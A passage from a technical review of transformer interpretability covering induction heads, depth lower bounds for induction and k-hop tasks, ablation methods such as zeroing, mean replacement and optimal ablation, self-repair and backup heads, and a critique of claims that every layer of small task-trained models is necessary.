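*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied a small transformer that had learned an induction task almost perfectly. It held the second layer's attention patterns and values at their normal settings and removed what the first-layer heads added directly to the output. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so by the end of training the first layer contributed almost entirely through the second. The experiment didn't test deleting the first layer outright, which would also have removed the information it passes to the second.

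Olsson and colleagues ablated heads in models with one to six layers. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text, by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. In models without feed-forward sublayers, almost all of this improvement appeared to come from induction heads. They consider this evidence only suggestive for models with feed-forward sublayers, where the heads' effects don't simply add up.

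In the models without feed-forward sublayers, the ablations kept the attention patterns frozen. This isolates what each head adds to the output, but it doesn't measure how much an induction head depends on a previous-token head, because the induction head still attends to the same token after the previous-token head's output is removed.

Olsson and colleagues found that in models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

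The timing could have another explanation, because the models might have learned several kinds of composition at once. The researchers therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key at j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Here, s is a learned number between 0 and 1. The change supplies the information that a previous-token head would normally provide. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the missing information about the previous token had limited the one-layer models.

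### Evidence from larger models

Olsson and colleagues also studied models with up to 13 billion parameters, but didn't have ablations for them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested composition in language models more directly, using sequences in which the correct next token depended on a hidden context. Ablating a single "context-matching" head substantially reduced a later induction head's attention to the right token. Ablating several such heads also lowered prediction accuracy much more than ablating the same number of random heads.

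The Pythia experiments by Baherwani and colleagues also show heads working together. On a repetition task, the model needed both a previous-token head and a copying head.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) ablated the 1% and 3% of heads that behaved most like induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, using random heads as a control. It concluded that induction heads are essential for pattern matching in in-context learning, but it did not test whether they depend on particular earlier heads.

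How much a model relies on induction heads also varies with the task and the position in the text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared them with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task demonstrated in the prompt. In a model grown deeper during training and another that reuses some of its layers, ablating induction heads did more damage at later positions in a 4,096-token text, eventually exceeding the damage from ablating function-vector heads. But function-vector heads mattered more when the models had to learn a task from a few examples.

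### Why one small layer isn't enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a one-layer transformer must grow with the length of the text to solve every induction problem. For a text of n tokens, with h heads, vectors of width m and p bits of precision, they show that:

h × m × p = Ω(n)

Ω means the product must grow at least in proportion to n. The result holds with only three symbols, and even when arbitrary functions replace the usual query, key and value matrices.

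The proof uses a communication problem in which Alice has a list of k bits and Bob wants one of them. They encode this as an induction task. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before each of the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, so the correct prediction is the bit that followed the first question mark.

In a one-layer transformer, each head's output is a weighted average that splits into a part from Alice's tokens and a part from Bob's. Alice can summarise her part in roughly m numbers of p bits per head, and Bob can use them to finish the calculation. If the transformer always gave the right answer, Bob could recover whichever bit he wanted from this short message. But to do that he would need a message of at least k bits, where k is about half of n.

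A second layer avoids this limit because the first layer has already combined each bit with the symbol before it, so Alice can no longer calculate her part without knowing where Bob put the question mark. Two layers can therefore solve the task with the number of heads and the width fixed, while precision grows only with log n.

The theorem doesn't fully explain why Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models failed. Those models had 12 heads, a width of 768 and a context of 8,192 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, h × m × p would be about 147,000, far more than the context length, so the theorem doesn't rule out their success. A sufficiently wide layer could gather the whole text into one vector, and the output function could then do the search. But real one-layer models use much simpler operations than the theorem allows, and training may not find such a solution even if it exists.

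*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes a similar limit on one-layer transformers for recognising correctly nested brackets.

### How depth grows with a chain of lookups

Some tasks require a model to use the result of one lookup to start another. In the sequence "b c a b a", the model starts from the final "a", finds the previous "a", and reads the "b" after it. From that "b", it finds the earlier "b" and reads the "c" after it. This is a two-hop induction task, and a k-hop task requires k lookups.

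Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that the number of layers doesn't have to grow in proportion to k. A transformer with the following depth is enough:

L = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

The brackets mean rounding down, so one hop takes two layers, four hops take four and 16 hops take six. The number of layers grows more slowly than the number of hops because the transformer does lookups at every position in parallel. After two layers, each position can hold the location of its own one-hop answer. In the third layer, a position attends to that location and reads the answer stored there, which completes two hops. The fourth layer can combine two two-hop results to complete four hops.

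The argument that fewer layers would not be enough for k-hop induction relies on a conjecture about parallel computing. It concerns many machines, each with too little memory for the whole input, that exchange messages in rounds. According to the conjecture, the number of rounds they need to tell one ring of n points from two rings of n/2 points grows at least in proportion to log n. Sanford and colleagues show that these machines can simulate each transformer layer in a fixed number of rounds. A transformer that solved k-hop induction with too few layers would therefore let the machines tell the rings apart in fewer rounds than the conjecture allows.

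The results apply under different conditions:

| Task and depth | Result | Heads and width | Precision | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, one layer | Impossible if h × m × p grows more slowly than n | Any within that limit | Any within that limit | None |
| Induction, two layers | Possible with at most n symbols | Both fixed | Grows with log n | None |
| k-hop, ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers | Possible with at most n symbols | One head, fixed width | Grows with log n | None |
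| k-hop, depth growing more slowly than log k | Impossible for even k that grows as a fixed power of n, up to √n | h × m at most of order k^(1−ε), for a fixed ε between 0 and 1 | Grows with log n | The ring conjecture |

The k-hop results also assume the model can do arbitrary calculations at each position, so they cover only the layers needed to move information between tokens. They apply to a single forward pass. A one-layer model that writes out intermediate tokens must write at least k of them, unless h × m × p grows at least in proportion to n/k⁶.

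Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens, with up to 16 hops. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could learn. Four layers handled up to four hops, five handled up to eight, and six handled up to 16. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate lookups in the theoretical construction.

Matching more tokens doesn't require the same increase in depth. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent an induction head that matches the last k tokens, instead of only the current one, for any k. An earlier construction with one head per layer used three layers. The tokens to match are all available at once, whereas in a k-hop task the model can't identify the second target until it has found the first.

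### Needing depth and needing a particular layer

A task may require at least L layers even though a trained model with more than L layers doesn't need any particular one of them. For example, a four-layer model might have previous-token heads in layers 1 and 2 and induction heads in layers 3 and 4, where either induction head can use the output of either previous-token head. Deleting any one layer would leave at least one working pair, so deleting layers one at a time would make every layer look unnecessary. Deleting layers 1 and 2 together would remove the previous-token information that both induction heads need, and induction would fail.

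If a model has only the minimum number of layers a task requires, each one is necessary. For example, removing either layer of a small two-layer transformer leaves a one-layer transformer, which can't solve the induction task on sufficiently long texts. If the model has more layers than the minimum, there is no such guarantee that each one is necessary.

A trained model can also depend on more layers than its task requires, because training may have spread the computation across all of them. For example, the bijection task from the wind-tunnel experiments could be solved with one layer. If deleting any layer of a six-layer model damages its predictions, that model depends on all six layers, but the task may need fewer.

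### What composition predicts about sharpness

Hypothesis elimination predicts that attention narrows gradually as successive layers rule out answers. Composition predicts sharp attention in specific heads, at whatever depth the information they need is available. Both accounts could be true in the same model, for different heads.

Induction heads fit the second pattern. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one in layer 7 that gave an average of 85% of its attention to the correct token on repeated random sequences, and another in layer 21 that gave 75%. Two selected heads are too few to establish a trend across layers. In a replication published with the paper, Tom Lieberum found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

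Early heads can be selective too. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examines how GPT-2 combines pieces of words such as "Liber" and "tarian". The weights alone show that first-layer attention favours nearby tokens and that some heads favour tokens that belong together. These preferences in the attention scores don't guarantee low entropy.

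A few composed heads may barely affect a layer's average entropy. If two of a layer's 12 heads have an entropy of 0.4 bits and the other ten have 6 bits, the average is 5.07 bits, only 16% below 6. A large fall in average entropy would therefore require many heads to sharpen, whether through composition, elimination or attention sinks.

In both accounts, later layers depend on earlier ones, so the damage from removing an early layer can't show which account is right. A better test would be to ablate one early head and measure the attention of every later head. If the layers work by composition, a few later heads should stop attending to their usual targets while most change little. If the early head had been ruling out answers, many later heads should instead spread their attention to cover those answers again. In the bijection task, researchers would need to exclude repeated inputs, because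 looking up their answers is itself an induction problem.

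## What it means for a layer to be necessary

Composition explains how damage to an early layer could spread to later ones. "The model needs this layer" can mean four different things, and each requires a different experiment.

| Claim | Experiment that tests it |
|---|---|
| Removing the layer harms this trained model | Remove or replace the layer's output, change nothing else, and measure the damage |
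| No other layer supplies the same information | Remove the layer together with others, and compare the joint damage with the separate damages |
| The model can't be repaired after the removal | Remove the layer, train the shortened model further, and see how much performance returns |
| No model without that layer could learn the task | Train shallower models from scratch, or prove that they can't represent a solution |

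Agarwal and colleagues deleted single layers of their six-layer model, which tested whether removing a layer does harm. Their conclusion that each layer makes a distinct contribution goes further, because it is also a claim about what the other layers do.

The claim about learning the task is strictly about the number of layers rather than a particular layer, because a five-layer model trained from scratch isn't a six-layer model with layer 3 missing. If no five-layer model can do a task, a six-layer model that loses a layer can't relearn it through further training. But a model's failure after a deletion doesn't show that five layers are too few, because a model may fail completely and then recover after brief retraining.

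Whether a layer is necessary also depends on how we measure the damage from removing it. When Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed layers from three language models in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, the most expendable layers differed depending on whether the damage was measured on web text or commonsense questions.

### Ways of taking a layer out

The simplest intervention is to skip the layer. Csordás and colleagues measure how much skipping layer s changes the work of each later layer l. If c(l) is that layer's contribution in the intact model and c̄(l) is its contribution after the skip, the relative change is:

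‖c(l) − c̄(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

A value of 0 means that layer l contributes exactly what it did before. The measure includes changes that pass through the layers in between. To isolate direct dependence, Csordás and colleagues remove layer s's contribution from a later layer's input without passing the change on to the layers after it.

A researcher can also zero the output of a single sublayer, either a(s) or m(s). Zeroing both is the same as skipping the layer. Zeroing only the attention output changes the feed-forward sublayer's input, so the effects of zeroing each sublayer separately need not add up to the effect of skipping the layer.

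Other methods replace the layer's output. In mean replacement, researchers average the layer's output over many texts and substitute that same average vector on every input. In resampling, they substitute the layer's output from a different text, and repeat this with several texts because any one of them may have an unusual effect.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls zeroing, mean replacement and resampling "total" ablation, because the replacement contains no information about the current input. Counterfactual ablation is only partial, because the replacement output comes from a closely matched prompt, such as the same sentence with different names, and so preserves what the two prompts share.

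Replacing a layer with a fitted linear map also lets information through. The researcher finds the matrix W and vector b for which W h(s) + b best predicts the layer's contribution over many texts, then runs the model with this formula instead. The formula uses only the stream at the current token, so it can't bring in information from other tokens. If the model still works, the layer's effect was nearly linear, but the information the layer adds may still be essential, because the map may be supplying it.

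### Damage without lost information

Suppose a layer adds the same vector to the residual stream for every text. The vector provides no information about the input, but the later layers were trained to work with it present. For example, earlier layers might write +1 to one component of the stream for English text and −1 for French, and the constant layer adds 5. A neuron in a later layer then computes max(0, x − 4), where x is the value of that component.

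| Treatment of the constant layer | Neuron's output for English | Neuron's output for French |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 2 (x = 6) | 0 (x = 4) |
| Zeroed | 0 (x = 1) | 0 (x = −1) |
| Replaced by its mean | 2 (x = 6) | 0 (x = 4) |

Zeroing the layer makes the neuron useless, although the two languages can still be told apart in the stream. Replacing the layer's output with its mean or a resampled output does no damage, because that output is always the same vector. Further training could completely repair the zeroed model by lowering the neuron's threshold from 4 to −1.

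Most components' outputs are partly constant and partly dependent on the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that zeroing an attention head's output removes both parts, whereas replacing it with its mean removes only the variation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model's components.

How much the choice between zeroing and mean replacement matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on small sets of units in several language models. In five of them, including Llama and Mistral models, the average activations were close to zero, and the accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988. In GPT-2, whose average activations often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

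The constant layer is an extreme case of a general problem. Later layers are trained only on streams that the intact model produces, but an ablation can create a stream that no input text would produce. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that models may respond to such streams erratically and that these responses are easy to misinterpret.

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. "Deletion" is the loss of the component's information about the input. "Spoofing" is the damage from the replacement itself, either because it resembles the output for a different input or because it contradicts the rest of the residual stream. For example, suppose a layer marks a sentence's subject as singular or plural. Resampling may mark a singular subject as plural, which could mislead later layers more than no mark at all.

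Mean replacement can cause spoofing too. If the layer writes +1 for singular and −1 for plural, and both are equally common, the mean is 0, which the layer never produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three more refined interventions, including one that changes the model's internal vectors along only a single average direction. All three moved the vectors away from their natural distribution.

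### Optimal ablation and other remedies

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant vector that does the least damage:

a* = the a that minimises the average of loss(model with the output fixed at a, intact model)

The loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. Li and Janson usually start from the component's mean output and adjust it by gradient descent, without changing the model's parameters.

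No total ablation can do less damage than substituting the best constant. If a method draws its replacement vectors at random, its expected damage is an average over many constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one. All these methods remove the same information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond the minimum to spoofing.

They tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward sublayer, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean replacement, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeroing. By this measure, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component did not come from losing the information it supplied.

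Optimal ablation can also make a component look less necessary than it is. Researchers fit the constant to a particular task, so it can contain information about the task, but not about the individual input. If a layer recognises that a prompt is a puzzle about names, a constant fitted only to such puzzles can provide the same information. The layer would seem unnecessary, although the model would need it when handling a mixture of tasks. Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because every constant may convey something to later layers.

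They also applied this method to many layers at once in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They fixed the attention outputs at the last token in all layers after a chosen one, but kept the feed-forward sublayers working. From about layer 35 onwards, the loss was below 0.01, so the prediction at the last token depended on almost no further information from other tokens. A tuned lens, which replaces all the remaining layers with one fitted linear map, never reached a loss that low. A linear map can therefore predict poorly even if the layers it replaced brought in no new information, because those layers may have been doing nonlinear processing on information already present.

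Another remedy is to compare the ablation with a control, a disturbance of the same size that is unrelated to what the block computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for an image model that combines attention with other kinds of layer, using controls with the same norm and position as the ablation. If a control does as much damage as the ablation, the size of the disturbance is enough to explain the damage.

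### When either of two layers is enough

Ablation can also make a layer look unnecessary because another layer does the same thing. Suppose a model chooses among ten answers, and two layers each raise the score of the correct one by 8. The other nine answers have a score of 0. Leaving out the final normalisation, the model's predictions are:

| Layers removed | Score of the correct answer | Probability of the correct answer | Loss (nats) |
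|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | Over 0.999 | Under 0.001 |
| Either one | 8 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Both | 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

Removing either layer has no effect on accuracy, but removing both reduces the model to guessing. Removing both adds about 380 times as much loss as the two separate removals combined, even though neither layer behaves differently when the other is removed. This is because either layer alone already brings the correct answer's probability so close to 1 that adding the other can hardly raise it.

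GPT-2 small has a similar redundancy on the task with names. Three "name-mover" heads help write the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct name's score normally leads the competing name's by 2.57, and that ablating all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate for most of the ablated heads' contribution. Ablating the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

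Finding such backups by trying every combination is impractical. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 groups of three, and the numbers are far larger for heads. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of each component in the intact model, including its single-ablation effect, may be unable to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Their method starts by removing a set S of components already known to matter. It then gives each remaining component u a score:

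score(u) = effect of ablating u when S is missing − effect of ablating u when S is present

They scored GPT-2's heads this way and checked whether the known backups ranked highest. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups responded to the loss of these particular name movers and not to damage in general.

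The method needs a suitable set S as input, so someone who doesn't know which layers share a function would still have to search for one.

### How later layers compensate

In the two-layer example, the remaining layer behaved the same after the ablation. In language models, later components often change their output and offset part of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport a person plays. For each sublayer, they compared two quantities:

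- The direct effect is how much the sublayer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer.
- The total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers replace the sublayer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation might also disrupt later layers. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Ablating attention in early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so these results are no evidence that early layers are dispensable.

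Two mechanisms produced the compensation. In some cases, a later attention sublayer contributed more to the answer. For example, ablating attention in layer 18 increased the contribution from attention in layer 20. Late feed-forward sublayers normally lower the score of the preferred answer, an effect McGrath and colleagues call "erasure", and they lowered it less after the ablation.

These mechanisms have different implications for necessity, but the total effect of an ablation can't distinguish them on its own. Suppose a layer adds 1 to the answer's score and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first layer also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. This correctly measures the first layer's net contribution to the intact model. If a backup layer instead starts adding 0.7 after the ablation, the score again falls by 0.3, although the first layer was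 contributing the full 1 to the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to individual heads in several model families, using ordinary text. They found self-repair in many later heads, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than offset the original loss, so removing the head raised the correct token's score.

Part of the repair came from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, and normalisation then divides it by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔD is the change in the head's direct effect, the correct token's score changes by:

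Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × ΔD

Suppose the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then lowers the score by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even if no later head or neuron responds. But normalisation also enlarges any positive scores of competing tokens, so the correct token's lead recovers less than its score does.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that, on the tokens where each head mattered most, normalisation made up for an average of about 30% of the head's direct effect. Zeroing changes the length of the residual stream vector more than other ablations do, so they suggest avoiding it or keeping the normalisation divisor fixed during an ablation. They also traced some self-repair to small groups of neurons that erase less after a head is ablated, though the neurons differ from one prompt to another.

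Rushing and Nanda speculate that models have backups because each layer improves the prediction held in the residual stream, so a later layer does whatever work an earlier one has left undone. They also note informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, which counts against this as a general explanation. It also suggests that the kinds of composition that depend on those heads may be harder to replace.

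### Compensation without a switch

A backup that contributes more after an ablation may not have switched on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the correct verdict. The researchers weakened this signal gradually instead of deleting it. They express its strength as a "dose", λ, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. Over this range, the contribution E of a later component to the verdict was close to a straight line:

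E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is the strength of its response. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model the component contributes −2, so it opposes the correct verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes +1. The component follows the same rule at every dose, but comparing only these two states would suggest that the ablation had recruited a backup.

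Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated, but the two studies used different models, tasks and components.

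This account also helps explain why self-repair looks so noisy. Zeroing a neuron changes its activation by a different amount on each prompt, so an average over prompts combines ablations of different strengths.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar relationship between whole layers. In five of seven open-weight model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When the researchers enlarged or reduced a layer's contribution before it reached the next layer, the reversal grew or shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the network. This would reduce the damage from skipping a layer, though they caution that complete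 removal creates states that don't occur in normal use.

The remaining heads can compensate for removed ones only up to a point. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more were removed, backup heads responded more strongly, and the heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less. By the tenth removal, there was almost no suppression left to reduce. This is one reason the damage from removing several components can't be predicted by adding up their separate effects.

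### Repairing the model or training a shallower one

The damage from removing a single layer can overstate how necessary the layer is if later layers work poorly because their input is unlike what they received in training. The damage can also understate the layer's necessity if another layer provides the same information or compensates for the loss. Both errors can affect the same measurement, so the size of the damage alone doesn't show whether the layer is necessary.

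Healing, which means briefly training the model on ordinary text after deleting a layer, can separate some of these cases when the model is tested again. In the example with the constant layer, this training would only have to adjust a threshold. If the deleted layer had provided information that no other layer did, training would have to rebuild its function elsewhere. Successful healing shows that the model can do without the layer after adjustment, but not that the layer was idle before. Failed healing may only mean that the training was too short. The intact model should receive the same training, since that might improve its performance too.

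To find out whether the task itself needs the layer, researchers have to train shallower models from scratch, preferably from several random starting points. They can make the layers wider to keep the number of parameters the same, so that the effect of reducing depth isn't confused with the effect of reducing size. If a shallower model succeeds, the task doesn't need the extra layer.

If the shallower model fails, training may have missed a solution. Only a proof can rule this out. For example, Sanford and colleagues proved that small one-layer transformers can't perform induction.

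## Small models in which removing any layer does damage

The strongest evidence that every layer matters comes from the six-layer transformer that Agarwal and colleagues trained on hidden bijections. They removed each layer in turn, including both its attention and feed-forward sublayers, and measured how far the entropy of the predictions moved from the correct value. Removing any one layer increased this error more than tenfold, averaged over three random seeds.

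They report the increase only as a ratio, which is hard to interpret because the intact model's error is so small. They give two figures for that error, 0.003 and 0.007 bits, so a tenfold increase would bring it to 0.03 or 0.07 bits. A model that correctly excludes 18 of the 20 outputs but splits its probability 60–40 between the two equally likely answers has an entropy error of 0.03 bits. A model that always gave all 20 outputs equal probability would be off by more than 1 bit on average. An increase of "more than an order of magnitude" could therefore mean slight miscalibration or complete failure.

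The entropy error can also understate the damage, because it ignores which outputs receive the probability. Averaging over seeds can hide exceptions. If removing one layer produced errors of 0.003, 0.1 and 0.1 bits in three separately trained models, the average would be more than 20 times the intact error, even though the first model didn't need the layer.

Removing one layer from a six-layer model is a drastic change, proportionally the same as removing 16 of GPT-3's 96 layers. Some of the damage may therefore come from later layers receiving unfamiliar input rather than from lost information.

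### One critical head

Agarwal and colleagues also ablated individual heads. One head in layer 0 mattered far more than any other. They call it the "hypothesis-frame head" because they think it sets up the representation of the possible answers. Many later heads were partly redundant.

A model can need a layer even if the layer's individual heads are redundant, because removing the layer removes six heads and a feed-forward sublayer together. The other heads might compensate when one is removed, or the model might depend mainly on the feed-forward sublayer. Zeroing the attention and feed-forward sublayers separately would help distinguish these cases. If zeroing the feed-forward sublayers caused most of the damage, sharp attention in the later layers would have little to do with why the model needs those layers.

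It is unclear what the three seeds changed. If each seed produced a separately trained model, the critical head could be any of the six in layer 0, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The chance of it having the same position in all three models would be only 1 in 36, and averaging would usually spread its effect over two or three positions. The averaged results show a single outstanding head, which suggests that the seeds changed only the test sequences or that one model dominated the average. In the first case, the ablation results describe one trained model.

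### Attention in the top layers

For the hidden-Markov task, Agarwal and colleagues trained a variant of their nine-layer transformer with attention disabled in the top two layers, which kept their feed-forward sublayers and residual connections. They trained both versions on sequences of 20 symbols and tested them on longer ones.

| Sequence length | Error of full model (bits) | Error without attention in top two layers (bits) | Ratio |
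|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 | 0.00157 | 21 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 | 44 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 | 62 |

At length 50, the variant's error is more than four times that of the MLP, which never learned to track the hidden state.

Unlike the models in the layer-removal experiments, this variant never had attention in its top layers, so its other components could learn to work without it. Its results show what a model can learn with less attention, but they don't measure how much the full model relies on the attention it has.

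At the training length, the variant learned the task well, with an error of 0.00157 bits, about half that of the intact bijection model. Agarwal and colleagues call it "only modestly worse" than the full model at this length, although its error is 21 times as large. Yet they treat a more than tenfold increase in the bijection model's error as evidence that no layer is redundant. Both judgements could still be right if the bijection errors are much larger in absolute terms.

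Both versions use a learned vector for each position, and training on 20-symbol sequences leaves the vectors for later positions untrained. The variant may fail on longer sequences only because it handles these untrained vectors less well. Training it on 50-symbol sequences would test this. Disabling attention in two middle layers instead would show whether the model needs attention near the top in particular or just more attention overall.

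In principle, seven layers with attention are enough for 50 symbols. The forward algorithm multiplies the old beliefs by one 5 × 5 matrix per symbol, and a model can group these multiplications in any way that keeps their order. One layer could read the probabilities in the header and form the matrix for each symbol. Each further layer could then multiply pairs of matrices, doubling the number of symbols each product covers, to 64 after six more layers. This assumes that the feed-forward sublayers can multiply matrices accurately, and training may not find such a solution.

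### Whether the bijection task needs six layers

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that "depth is not redundant" and that removing any layer increases error more than tenfold in both tasks. The figure they cite for this covers only the bijection model. They also don't report retraining transformers with fewer layers, which would show whether the tasks need the depth.

The paper contrasts its transformers with the failed MLPs, which it calls "wide, shallow architectures". But those MLPs had 18 to 20 layers, two to three times as many as the transformers, and they also had residual connections. Their failure shows that depth without attention wasn't enough, but leaves open whether a two-layer transformer would fail.

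Dalal and colleagues varied depth and width together. Their 25-million-parameter model has eight layers instead of six, and its residual stream is 512 numbers wide instead of 192. Its error on rotations with ordinary number tokens was 0.008 bits, compared with 0.12 for the smaller model, but either the extra layers or the extra width could explain the improvement.

If inputs never repeat, one attention sublayer can solve the original bijection task, because a head can average the earlier outputs and the model can then suppress every symbol in that average. This construction does not come from Agarwal and colleagues, and their transformer may not use it.

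It can also be very accurate. Suppose the output matrix multiplies the head's average by −180. At step k, each used symbol then has a score of −180/(k − 1), and each unused symbol has a score of 0. At step 19, each of the 18 used symbols has a score of −10. Together they receive about 0.04% of the probability, and the two remaining symbols share the rest equally. Over all 19 steps, the average entropy error is about 0.0005 bits, less than a fifth of the trained model's 0.003. This calculation leaves out normalisation. At step 1, when there are no earlier outputs, the feed-forward sublayer has to cancel whatever the head returns.

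The construction gives the wrong answer when an input repeats, because it then suppresses the correct output. The MLP's score also suggests that the test sequences contained repeats. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the MLP learned only the overall distribution of outputs, which gives each symbol a probability of 1/20. Without repeats, a model that always made this prediction would have an average error of 1.11 bits. If each input were instead drawn at random from all 20 symbols, about a third of the queries would be repeats and the expected error would be 1.85 bits, which matches the MLP's reported error.

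Two layers are also enough to handle repeats, because a previous-token head and an induction head can together look up the earlier answer and outweigh the suppression. If the trained model needs all six of its layers, it must be because of how training distributed the computation across them.

Repeated inputs also affect what the layer removals measure. Removing a layer might prevent the model from looking up earlier pairs while leaving its predictions for new inputs intact. The average error would still rise sharply, but that increase wouldn't be evidence that the layer eliminates hypotheses. Reporting the errors for new and repeated inputs separately would resolve this.

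The hidden-Markov task is more likely to need several layers. Even when the probabilities were fixed, the single attention sublayer that Piotrowski and colleagues studied made only partial Bayesian updates.

### Small models retrained at different depths

Some evidence suggests that training spreads one computation over however many layers a model has. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) compares transformers of different depths, trained on the same synthetic data, with a theoretical network that performs belief propagation in seven steps. The pattern of similarity across layers stayed much the same at every depth, as if deeper transformers "stretch" the same steps over more layers. Transformers below a minimum depth made worse predictions.

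If training spread a two-layer solution to the bijection task across six layers, the model might need all six. But the evidence that it did comes from comparing the layers' internal vectors, not from removing layers.

Whether extra depth improves predictions depends on the problem. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares deep models with one-layer models on tasks that require inferring a hidden quantity from examples. When the hidden quantity had a Gaussian prior, depth gave no advantage. When the hypotheses formed a tree, the deep model beat the best non-adaptive strategy, in which earlier findings don't guide the rest of the search. A deep model can use the results of one layer to direct the search in the next. The bijection task without repeats offers little scope for this, because a model can check whether one output has appeared without using information about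 the others.

*Learning Source Structure* (2026) makes a comparison missing from the wind-tunnel experiments. It measures how far transformers with two, four and eight layers fall short of a Bayesian benchmark when predicting sequences from a source whose rules they must infer. When the two-layer and four-layer models were trained on the same 6.4 million sequences, the largest gap after 64 tokens was 0.220 bits for two layers and 0.040 bits for four. For eight layers trained on 25.6 million sequences, the gaps ranged from −0.0017 to 0.0066 bits.

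The improvement from two layers to four is good evidence that depth helped on that task, at least for a fixed amount of training data. The eight-layer models were trained on four times as much data, so we can't attribute their smaller gaps to depth alone. Doubling their training from 12.8 to 25.6 million sequences reduced the gap after 1,024 tokens by 0.0045 to 0.0096 bits, which is as large as some of the remaining differences between models.

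### Models that tolerate missing layers

Other task-trained models depend far more on some layers than on others. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) studied six transformers that classify the rows of a table using labelled rows in the context. Like the wind-tunnel models, such transformers usually learn from synthetic tasks and approximate Bayesian predictions. On 49 classification tasks, skipping an early layer generally did the most damage, while skipping a middle or late layer did little or no damage. In two of the models, TabICL and LimiX-2M, skipping early layers did fairly little damage, probably because these models process the table more thoroughly before it enters the main stack.

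To see whether later layers compensated for a skipped one, the researchers trained a separate decoder for each layer to turn its output into a prediction. When they skipped a middle or late layer, predictions often worsened at the next layer and then recovered in the layers after that. When they skipped the first layer, predictions generally didn't recover.

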